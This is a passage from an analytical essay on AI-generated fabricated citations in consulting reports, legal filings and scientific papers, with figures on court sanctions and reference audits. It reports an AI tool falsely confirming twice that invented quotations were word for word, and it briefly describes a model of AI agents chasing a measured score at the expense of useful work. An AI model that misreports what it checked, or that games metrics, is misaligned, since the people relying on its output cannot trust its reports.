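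Deloitte maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings or recommendations. That may well be true, since staff used AI tools on the citations only after the review was over. But if the conclusions stayed the same when the sources were removed, it is unclear why the report cited them.

### Other reports with invented sources

Weeks after the Australian refund, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a similar problem in Canada. A Deloitte report on the shortage of nurses and doctors, written for a provincial government, cited several fake studies and attributed them to real researchers.

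The other large firms have had similar problems. *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) describes how KPMG withdrew a 2025 report about AI in business after the company GPTZero analysed its 45 citations. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI text, so it gains from finding such cases, but anyone can check whether a cited source exists. In August 2026, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* described fabricated citations and footnotes in several PwC reports from 2024 to 2026. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reports up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies in an Accenture paper. Governments have made the same mistake without using consultants. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five official or semi-official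 documents with AI-generated text or citations.

Several of these publications were marketing, which clients don't pay for and few people act on, so the cost comparison would predict little checking. It would predict much more checking of a government-commissioned report, which makes the Australian and Canadian cases more worrying. Nobody knows what share of consultants' work has such errors, because most of it goes privately to the client and outsiders like Rudge never see it.

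### Is checking the new bottleneck?

If AI makes drafting almost effortless, most of the work of producing a trustworthy document is checking it. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the net value of AI in legal practice is often negligible, because lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court and any gain in efficiency therefore brings a correspondingly greater need to verify by hand. Yuvaraj presents this as a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

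In *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (Slaw, 2025), a practitioner objects that lawyers have always had to verify junior colleagues' memos and that editing a draft is faster than writing one. The practitioner also points out that Yuvaraj has no data on how long anything takes, which is fair, though the critique has no timings either. In the comments, another lawyer replies that an invented case creates a new kind of work, because someone may search for a long time before concluding that it doesn't exist, which is seldom a problem with cases found in a textbook.

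Both could be right, depending on how deep the check has to go. Suppose a brief takes twelve hours to research and write by hand, and two hours to edit from an AI draft. If confirming that 30 cases exist takes four hours, the lawyer saves six. If the lawyer must read each judgment, at 20 minutes apiece, checking takes ten hours and the AI draft saves no time. A lawyer who works mostly on contracts, with few citations to look up, could save a lot of time.

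Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. In their model, verifying a task costs w × t ÷ S, where w is the expert's wage, t is the time before an error shows up, and S is the expert's stock of experience. That time may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a bad venture investment. Firms will pay for verification only up to a budget, B. When AI can do a task for less than a human's wage but verification costs more than B, the task falls into the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms profit from using the AI unchecked. Making firms liable for the damage raises B, which shrinks the zone.

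Catalini and colleagues expect the zone to grow, because computing keeps getting cheaper while human time does not. This expectation follows partly from their definitions. Once software can do a check, such as running a test on a program, they count it as execution, so only slow human checks still count as verification. How much of today's checking machines could take over is an empirical question, which can't be answered from the model alone.

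Firms do not necessarily spend too little on checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose AI agents chase a measured score at the expense of useful work. When all the firms verify more, useful output and wages rise, so each firm earns less from verification than it expected. If the firms share no common risk, society would gain from a small coordinated cut in verification. However, it would also gain if firms moved a little of their spending from extra AI capacity to verification, because in this model they buy too much AI for the amount of checking they do.

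### Checking where errors are likely

Firms can check only some of a brief's citations. Picking half at random halves the cost but also catches only half the errors, so it is no better value than checking them all. Checking the riskiest citations is much better value. Suppose that five of the 30 citations are to obscure cases and each has a 0.5% chance of being false, while the other 25 each have a 0.02% chance. The overall risk is still about 3%. Checking only the five costs $100, removes about five-sixths of the risk, and pays once the loss from a false citation exceeds about $4,000, compared with $20,300 for checking all 30. A firm that checks only these five is being reasonable, provided it has estimated the risks correctly.

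Random samples help organisations find out what the risks are. A firm that checks 300 random citations and finds none false can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the firm would need to check about 3,000 and again find none false. At $20 each, that would cost $60,000, and the firm would have to start again when the model changed.

Checking a random sample can also catch errors that nobody thought to look for. A risk-based check at Deloitte might well have skipped the citations, since formatting must have looked like the AI's safest task. But if 5% of a report's references are false, looking up 30 at random will find at least one false reference nearly 80% of the time.

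## What has happened in legal drafting?

Most court filings are public, unlike a consultant's private report, which outsiders seldom see, and opposing lawyers have good reason to look for mistakes in them. A legal argument rests on authorities, the statutes and earlier decisions that a judge must follow or may find persuasive. The lawyer cites each authority so that the judge can look it up. If a cited authority doesn't exist, the part of the argument that depends on it has no support.

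A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, no matter who or what wrote the draft. In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules treats the signature as a promise that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the claims. Law has a much fuller public record of AI errors than consulting does because other people check filings and judges publish what they find, not necessarily because lawyers make more errors.

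The first case to become famous was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database, records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

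Castel attached one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his order as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main databases American lawyers use to check citations, then automatically loaded the case's full text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. They removed the text within days.

### What the court database counts

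Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common such cases were. It held about 712 decisions by the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin listed 1,352 in late April 2026 and 1,455 by 17 May. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 on the site in October, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives 2,334 for late November.

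Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court or tribunal does more than mention someone's use of AI in passing, and finds or implies that the person relied on invented material. Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged. Many entries end in a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions. The database leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, that the judge ignored, or that the other side pointed out privately. It also leaves out contracts and letters of advice, which judges read only if there is a dispute.

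The total is small next to the number of lawsuits. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Clio, which sells software to law firms, estimates in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* that there has been about one documented case for every 41,000 American court cases since the start of 2023. That rate is a minimum, and many of those court cases presumably never involved a brief with citations.

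The flow of new decisions also seems to be slowing. Charlotin has found 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from roughly the first eight weeks of the fourth. But many decisions are added to the database late. Of the 944 it now holds from before 2026, only about 712 were there when the year began. The fourth-quarter figure therefore means very little, and the third-quarter figure could still rise a good deal. The first two quarters should be nearly complete by now, and the count fell 6% between them. It seems safe to conclude that the rapid growth of 2025 has stopped, but not yet that the numbers are falling fast.

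Britain has far fewer known cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 by late October, including suspected ones. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases affected by AI problems in 2026. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a personal statement that would make a judge weep. Judges can look up a citation, but they have no comparable way to check whether a witness statement is in the witness's own words.

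### Which lawyers were caught

Of the 1,492 American decisions in the database that Vaquill counted in October 2026, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. People who can't afford a lawyer usually can't afford a legal research database either, and many of them now draft with AI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI in more than a third of civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in two California counties in 2026.

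Lawyers have less excuse. The American decisions involving a lawyer also rose quickly, from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026.

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the lawyers in 114 American cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025. They came from 129 firms and public offices. Half of these (65) were solo practices, 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and only 11 were larger firms. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

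Small firms do a large share of American court work, and without knowing how large, we can't tell whether 90% is more than their share or conclude that they are careless. They also have fewer people to check a draft and less money for research subscriptions, which was the problem in *Mata*. The tilt towards plaintiffs may arise because individuals who sue tend to hire small firms.

Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, Westlaw's tools in six, and Lexis's in three. Vaquill found a similar pattern a year later in a larger set, where 117 decisions named a tool. About 57 of those named ChatGPT, and between 30 and 40 named a product sold specifically to lawyers. A firm therefore can't solve the problem by banning ChatGPT. The counts don't show which tool is riskiest, because nobody knows how many lawyers used each one without trouble.

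### How a false citation gets past several lawyers

*Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 case in a Californian federal court, shows how invented research can pass from one law firm to another. *AI in the courts* (Ehrlich, 2025) reproduces much of the order. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline for a brief, and some of the cases in it did not exist. The lawyer sent the outline to K&L Gates, a much larger firm working for the same client, without mentioning AI. Lawyers there used the material in the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

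The brief went to a special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case. He couldn't find two of the decisions it cited and emailed the lawyers. Later that day they sent a revised brief without those two, and an associate thanked him for catching them. The revised brief still contained about half a dozen other AI errors.

The lawyers at K&L Gates had some excuse for the first brief. They received the research from colleagues, whom lawyers normally assume have read the cases, and nobody had told them otherwise. The second brief is much harder to defend. The lawyers treated the two cases that the special master couldn't find as the only errors, but he had come across those two without checking the whole brief. That was strong evidence that the other cases needed checking too.

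He ordered the firms to pay $31,100, struck out the briefs and refused the plaintiff's requests for evidence. The plaintiff had presumably never seen the outline but lost that part of the case because of it.

A tight deadline, like trust in a colleague, can lead lawyers to file a brief without checking it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. Two were fined $3,000 each. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and was not fined after accepting responsibility.

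Some lawyers do check AI output, but they use AI to do it instead of the source documents. Ehrlich describes a patent lawyer who asked an AI tool for supporting quotations from documents he had uploaded. He asked it to confirm that the quotations were word for word, then to double-check, and it confirmed them both times. He then gave the result to a different AI, which missed the errors and added more. Only two of the 48 citations in the chart he filed were real. Opening the documents would have exposed the problem almost immediately.

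Lawyers can also introduce errors after the research is finished. In a copyright case against Anthropic, an associate at the large firm Latham & Watkins used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to format a reference to a real article. Claude kept the correct link and page numbers but supplied a false title and authors, and the firm missed these errors in its manual check. Deloitte staff in Australia made a similar mistake when they let AI tools complete their references.

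The other side's lawyers are supposed to catch errors that the filing lawyers miss, but this safeguard fails if they use AI in the same way. When neither side reads the authorities, only the court is left to do so. Amir (2026), in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario*, reports that in June 2026 a judge in Mississippi removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it.

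Courts make these mistakes too. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors, and Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, criticised them for the errors. Both judges told him that someone on their staff had used AI and that the draft had gone out before the usual review. An error in a ruling is more serious than one in a brief, because the parties have to obey the ruling and later lawyers may cite it.

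### Why legal research tools still get cases wrong

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers try to prevent citations of invented cases with retrieval-augmented generation. When a lawyer types a question, the software searches a database of real decisions for passages that seem relevant and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. The model bases its answer on these passages, so it can copy a real citation instead of generating a plausible one.

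This makes invention much rarer, but the answer may still describe the case incorrectly. The search may return a decision from the wrong state because the wording is similar, or one that a higher court has since overturned. The model may also present a dissenting judge's words as the court's ruling. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender gives the example of asking whether Missouri courts recognise temporary insanity as a defence. The Westlaw and Lexis tools might answer that the courts are split and cite a real case, but "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says."

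The best-known test of these products is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal in 2025. The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions meant to expose weaknesses, registered them in advance so they couldn't drop inconvenient ones, and checked the answers by hand. The specialised tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools.

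Magesh and colleagues counted any answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. A real case cited for the wrong rule therefore counts, though people often quote these figures as if a third of Westlaw's citations were to imaginary cases. The questions were also harder than a normal day's research, so lawyers can't use the rates to predict how often they will see an error at work.

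LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about the test results because the products tested are now more than two years old. But it also discusses *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One brief can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that the companies have not eliminated them. Many of the companies once said they had, or nearly had. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) notes that Charlotin compared their old and new marketing and found that most had overclaimed and later backed away, at least implicitly.

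Results from newer tests are mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models that found no consistent fall in the rate of hallucinated citations. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The models of late 2026 are much better than both, so this result may not apply to them. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites several benchmarks from 2026 that still find invented citations and answers that don't match the retrieved text.

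*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, tested AI-written briefs. The briefs cited real cases, but even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute will notice a needless concession.

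*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI tools should change to ask whether the cited authority supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at that stage of the case. A tool could do badly on such a test even if it invents nothing.

### What trials of AI in legal work have found

To find out whether lawyers would do better without AI, we need trials that compare people working with and without it, because a record of only failures can't show this. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned upper-level law students to do six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a legal research tool that uses retrieval), OpenAI's o1-preview (a general model without retrieval), or no AI.

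Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity significantly in five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The gains were especially large for complex tasks such as drafting a persuasive letter. Earlier trials with GPT-4 had mostly found that people worked faster, with less effect on quality.

Students using o1-preview handed in work with some hallucinations. Those using Vincent AI had about as many as those using no AI, since people also misdescribe cases. This is a better comparison than Magesh and colleagues could make, because they tested the tools without a lawyer reading the answers. A tool can have a high error rate on its own and still do no harm to the finished work if the user catches enough of the errors.

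The trial differed from legal practice because its participants were students who knew that someone would grade their work and who had no clients or other cases. It was also too small to measure rare errors well. If one memo in 500 contains an invented case, a few hundred memos may well contain none, but a busy firm would still file several a year. The students' gains are therefore compatible with Charlotin's collection, since AI can improve the average brief while a few lawyers file briefs with errors that no competent person would make by hand.

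### Old duties and new rules

Courts had rules against citing nonexistent law long before ChatGPT. Castel wrote in *Mata* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the main professional body for American lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies existing duties such as competence and candour to generative AI. Under the opinion, managers must set clear policies for their firms. It sets no fixed standard for checking because, in a passage quoted by Vaquill, the amount needed "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". This is sensible, but it lets a lawyer who may trust the tool too much decide how much to check.

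The English High Court took a harder line in June 2025, when it dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a barrister had relied on five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, a layman who had used AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities were fictitious. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that the worst conduct could amount to contempt of court or even the crime of perverting the course of justice. It also said that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps.

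Some American courts have written new rules. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library. The State Bar of California has proposed something similar. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a certification rule but decided against it.

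Clio argues that lawyers need to follow the rules they already have, and that AI-specific rules will become outdated. Florida's rule does add little to what a signature already meant. But a lawyer who has to state that every case exists may remember that nobody has checked, and will find it harder to plead ignorance afterwards. The rule is weaker against subtler errors, because a lawyer could honestly confirm that a case exists, and that its name and page number are right, without having understood what it decided.

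### What it costs to be caught

The penalties vary widely. Vaquill counted 587 American decisions involving lawyers, of which 158 included a dollar amount, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. The largest amount was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. These amounts include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees, which are often larger than the fines. Bloomberg Government reported that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

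Judges can also impose non-financial penalties. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge in a Massachusetts insurance case barred a lawyer from continuing to represent the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay costs of up to $10,000. Other judges have suspended lawyers, referred them to their regulator, or dismissed the claim. Dismissal mainly harms the client, who usually had no way of knowing about the lawyer's mistake.

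How a lawyer responds once the errors are discovered can affect the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Another court suspended two lawyers for six months and said an early admission might have earned a lighter penalty. In Colorado, a lawyer who noticed the fake cases before a hearing kept quiet and then blamed an intern. He received a suspension of a year and a day, most of which he did not have to serve.

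When courts are lenient with lawyers who admit their mistakes, more lawyers are encouraged to own up, which saves everyone a long search for cases that don't exist. It also means the heavier penalties mostly punish dishonesty. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief and apologises promptly can often expect a warning, so the penalty for not checking is still fairly light.

### Have penalties changed what lawyers do?

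Ehrlich expected the profession to learn from *Mata* and admits being wrong. The number of American decisions involving lawyers rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025, after two years of sanctions and news stories.

That doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because far more lawyers were using AI and far more people were looking for its errors. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) reports that nearly 70% of surveyed lawyers use AI for legal research. Hicks reports that AI use among students working at law firms over the summer rose from 80% in 2025 to 96% in 2026. Opposing lawyers have also learned that they can claim their costs for exposing a fake citation. If AI use triples and the chance of getting caught doubles, the number of cases will grow sixfold even if lawyers are as careful as before.

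The same reasoning makes the levelling-off in 2026 more encouraging than it looks. AI use has kept growing and judges show no sign of losing interest, so the number of invented cases per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. Fear of sanctions may have helped too, but we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed. Comparing similar courts, some that punish these errors severely and some that punish them leniently, would be more informative. Errors may also have shifted from invented cases to misdescribed ones, which judges are less likely to notice. The count would then fall without the filings becoming much more reliable.

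Financial penalties alone seem unlikely to have changed lawyers' behaviour much. The hypothetical firm with a very accurate tool, which spends $600 on each check, would save money by checking only if it expected a fine of more than $10,300. The median payment is less than a third of that. Public embarrassment and the loss of clients may well frighten lawyers more. Even so, Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, including one whom courts criticised in four cases within 30 days.

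Ignorance is no longer a good explanation either. In November 2026 a Delaware judge ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 in *Leiske v. Kidd*. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that quotations in his filing did not appear in the cases he cited, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. The cases were real, so anyone who checked only that they existed would have found nothing wrong with the corrected version.

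## What has happened in scientific research?

In scientific research, there is no opposing lawyer who gains if a paper's sources are false. Peer reviewers, the outside researchers who assess a paper for a journal, are usually unpaid and concentrate on the methods and results. But nearly every paper lists its references, and software can check millions of them against scholarly databases to see whether the cited works exist. As in law, invented sources are therefore the best-measured sign of unchecked AI use.

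### Counting references that match nothing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers were preprints, which are posted before or without peer review, from the archives arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law), plus a 10% sample of the published biomedical articles in PubMed Central.

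Software extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large scholarly databases, matching 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and extracting the titles a second time cut it to 1.54%. The software then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Some references that still had no match were real, because databases miss obscure journals and software misreads titles. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that earlier level as ordinary error and counted only the excess as false, so they did not have to decide which individual references were false. If five references in 1,000 had no match before language models and nine have none now, the estimate is four false references per 1,000.

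| Archive | False references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month | Earlier publications of the last author, compared with similar papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 62% fewer |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 63% fewer |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 73% fewer |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 27% fewer |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 false references in the four archives in all of 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. They cannot prove that AI produced these references, but arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more false references (a correlation of 0.44). The same pattern holds for individual papers.

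The steepest rise in invented references didn't begin until mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* explains the delay by noting that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a paper. That accounts for at most a little over a third of the delay, and it doesn't apply to arXiv, which usually posts papers within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the rise came with newer tools that search the web and assemble references automatically. These tools should invent a smaller share of their references, but researchers may be taking far more references from them.

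### Many papers with a few errors each

Many researchers contributed to these numbers, not just a small group posting junk. The share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by between 1.4 and 7.4 percentage points, depending on the archive. The share in which at least half had no match rose by 2 points on SSRN and by less than 0.2 points everywhere else. We would expect this pattern if researchers asked a model for some references, got mostly real ones and pasted them all in.

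Researchers whose papers contain fake references tend to have published less, as the last column of the table shows. Zhao and colleagues point out that newer researchers take up AI tools more readily and know less of the literature, so a fake title is harder for them to recognise. Their output has risen, though, and by 2025 they were publishing about as much as comparable authors.

Papers by one author or a small team had much higher rates than papers by large teams. This is weak evidence against the worry that people in a group leave the checking to each other, though large teams may differ in other ways, such as having a senior member who knows the field.

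### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv has volunteer moderators who screen submissions but do not review them in depth. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and false references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the false references got through. The moderators were not auditing reference lists, so they stopped false references only when something else about the paper looked bad.

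Journals are supposed to be stricter than preprint servers. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the false references were still there. This figure excludes preprints that every journal rejected, so it isn't the share of all false references that journals miss.

Journals seem to reject many papers with fake references. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, interviewed an editor of a political economy journal who rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for this reason. The head of Grounded AI, which sells reference checks to publishers, told them that its tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. So journals may well catch papers with many false references, but they seldom correct the reference list of a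 paper they have accepted.

### Why two audits disagree about medicine

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) audited nearly 2.5 million PubMed Central articles from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

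Topaz and colleagues found the same trend as Zhao and colleagues, but a much lower rate of fabricated references. For the last quarter of 2025, they found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in PubMed Central. They checked about 39 references per paper on average, so the rate was roughly 0.013%, or one reference in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central a few months earlier was 0.27%, or one in 370, which is about 20 times as high.

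Most of the gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that belongs to a real article in the main American index of medical research. An invented article has no such number, so it could enter the audit only if its reference carried a real article's number, perhaps because a model made up a number that happened to exist or because a publisher's software attached the nearest match. The audit's software compared each title with the record under its number and searched four databases for the titles that didn't match.

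About 28.5 million references had no identifier, and the researchers excluded them because most were to websites, books and reports. But an invented journal article would normally fall into this group too. If about 1.2% of the excluded references were false, that alone would close the gap. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* made the same point, citing a materials science paper they had found outside PubMed. It had nine apparently invented references, some attributed to authors with the suspicious names J. Doe and J. Smith.

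The audits also define a false reference differently. If an AI tool reworded the title of a real paper, Zhao and colleagues could count the reference as false, while Topaz and colleagues tried to classify such cases as ordinary errors. Three people checked 500 results for Topaz and colleagues and found that 91% of the references the software flagged as fabricated were fabricated. The team did not measure how many it missed, so its figure is best read as a minimum with good evidence behind each case. Zhao and colleagues' higher figure is probably closer to the true number of references that don't lead to a real paper, but it would also include references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons.

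A third estimate, from a *Nature* article by Naddaf and Quill, supports the same conclusion. Grounded AI screened more than 4,000 publications of 2025 from five large publishers for the article, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65 contained a reference to a work that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, seven times the share of affected papers in the Topaz audit for the same year, even though the journalists didn't check the other 3,900. If the same rate held for all of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

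### Computer scientists and their reference lists

False references appear even in papers by computer scientists, who build the models. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Software picked out 2,950 papers with a suspicious reference, and the researchers checked those by hand. The number of papers with at least one false reference rose from 20 (0.3%) in 2024 to 275 (2.6%) in 2025. At the last conference of 2025, 3.7% of papers had at least one, and most of those had been accepted to the more selective tracks.

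Only 295 of the 2,950 flagged papers contained a false reference, so an editor who rejected every flagged paper would have been wrong nine times out of ten. Flags were much more reliable when a paper had several. Of the 77 papers with four or more suspicious references, 59 had a false one. Sakai and colleagues advise against automatic penalties, partly because authors can copy a false entry from a source they have reason to trust.

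Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced one such case in *GHOSTCITE*. Sixteen papers at three AI conferences cited a well-known paper under a slightly wrong title, apparently because a conference website's "cite" button supplied it. In their audit of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security, the share with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The increase is much smaller than the one Sakai and colleagues found, but the baseline includes copied mistakes like this one and references to real documents that outsiders can't get.

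Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) made a stricter count for research on teaching computing. In *Testing Our Foundations*, they called a reference hallucinated only if it contained details they could show to be false, such as a page range that no article occupies. At the field's main symposium, they found 3 such references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers had at least one.

Xu and colleagues also asked 94 researchers how they handle references, and 39 admitted to copying reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 cited AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 31 said they often came across hallucinated references. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected that a reference was fake. These are self-reports, so the true figures may be worse, though the sample of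 reviewers is small.

Copying a bibliography entry without checking it is much riskier when the entry comes from a language model, because the cited paper may not exist. The habit used to be fairly sensible, since an entry exported from a publisher's site might contain a typo but almost certainly referred to a real paper.

Reviewers have little reason to make up for this. The median paper in the language technology study had 39 references, so looking them up at a minute each would add about 40 minutes to an unpaid job. References that don't turn up take far longer to settle. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to verify 2,530 of them. In their survey, 86 of 94 respondents put the main responsibility for references on authors, and 66 strongly supported automatic checks at submission.

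### Do false references matter?

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the Topaz audit was "simplistic" because it gave every false reference the same weight. A reference in an introduction may only show that other people have written about the subject. If it is fake, an editor can delete it without affecting the results.

In other papers the references are the evidence. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, imagine a review of 100 articles on a drug, five of which mention a certain side effect. If those five articles don't exist, the finding has no basis. They argue that this amounts to fabricating data, and that a researcher who used an AI tool and never checked its output acted recklessly, which is enough for misconduct under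 American federal rules. They don't extend this argument to false references in general. But Topaz's team found that the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, so the errors are more common in the papers where they can do the most damage.

Hosseini regards invented papers as the "tip of the iceberg" and considers inaccurate or selective citation of real papers the bigger problem. Resnik and Hosseini cite a meta-analysis in which almost 17% of the statements that medical papers attributed to a source were inaccurate. In about half of those cases, the source did not support the claim at all. These unsupported claims make up around 8% of statements, some thirty times the higher estimate for nonexistent references in biomedicine. This supports Hosseini's view, though the comparison is rough because one figure is a share of statements and the other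 is a share of references.

Researchers were misdescribing each other's work long before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused most of that 8%. It isn't clear whether AI is making the problem worse. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorts such errors into types, but annotators deliberately created its incorrect examples, so it doesn't measure how common they are in real papers. A model that summarises a whole article might misdescribe it less often than a researcher who has read only the abstract, but nobody has measured this on a large scale.

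Editors disagree about what to do when they find a false reference in a published paper. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading medical journals, want every such paper retracted because authors are responsible for everything they sign. Topaz prefers a correction when the reference is incidental. In the audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two false references. By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

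Retracting papers over faulty references would deter carelessness, but it would also remove some sound work. Naddaf and Quill describe a dentistry paper that cited a real preprint with a garbled title, the wrong journal and a link that did not lead to it. A co-author said the reference came from a model's suggestion and slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the reference, which the paper's conclusions did not depend on. But in one paper in the Topaz audit, 18 of the 30 references seem to be fabricated, and there seems little reason to trust the rest of the paper.

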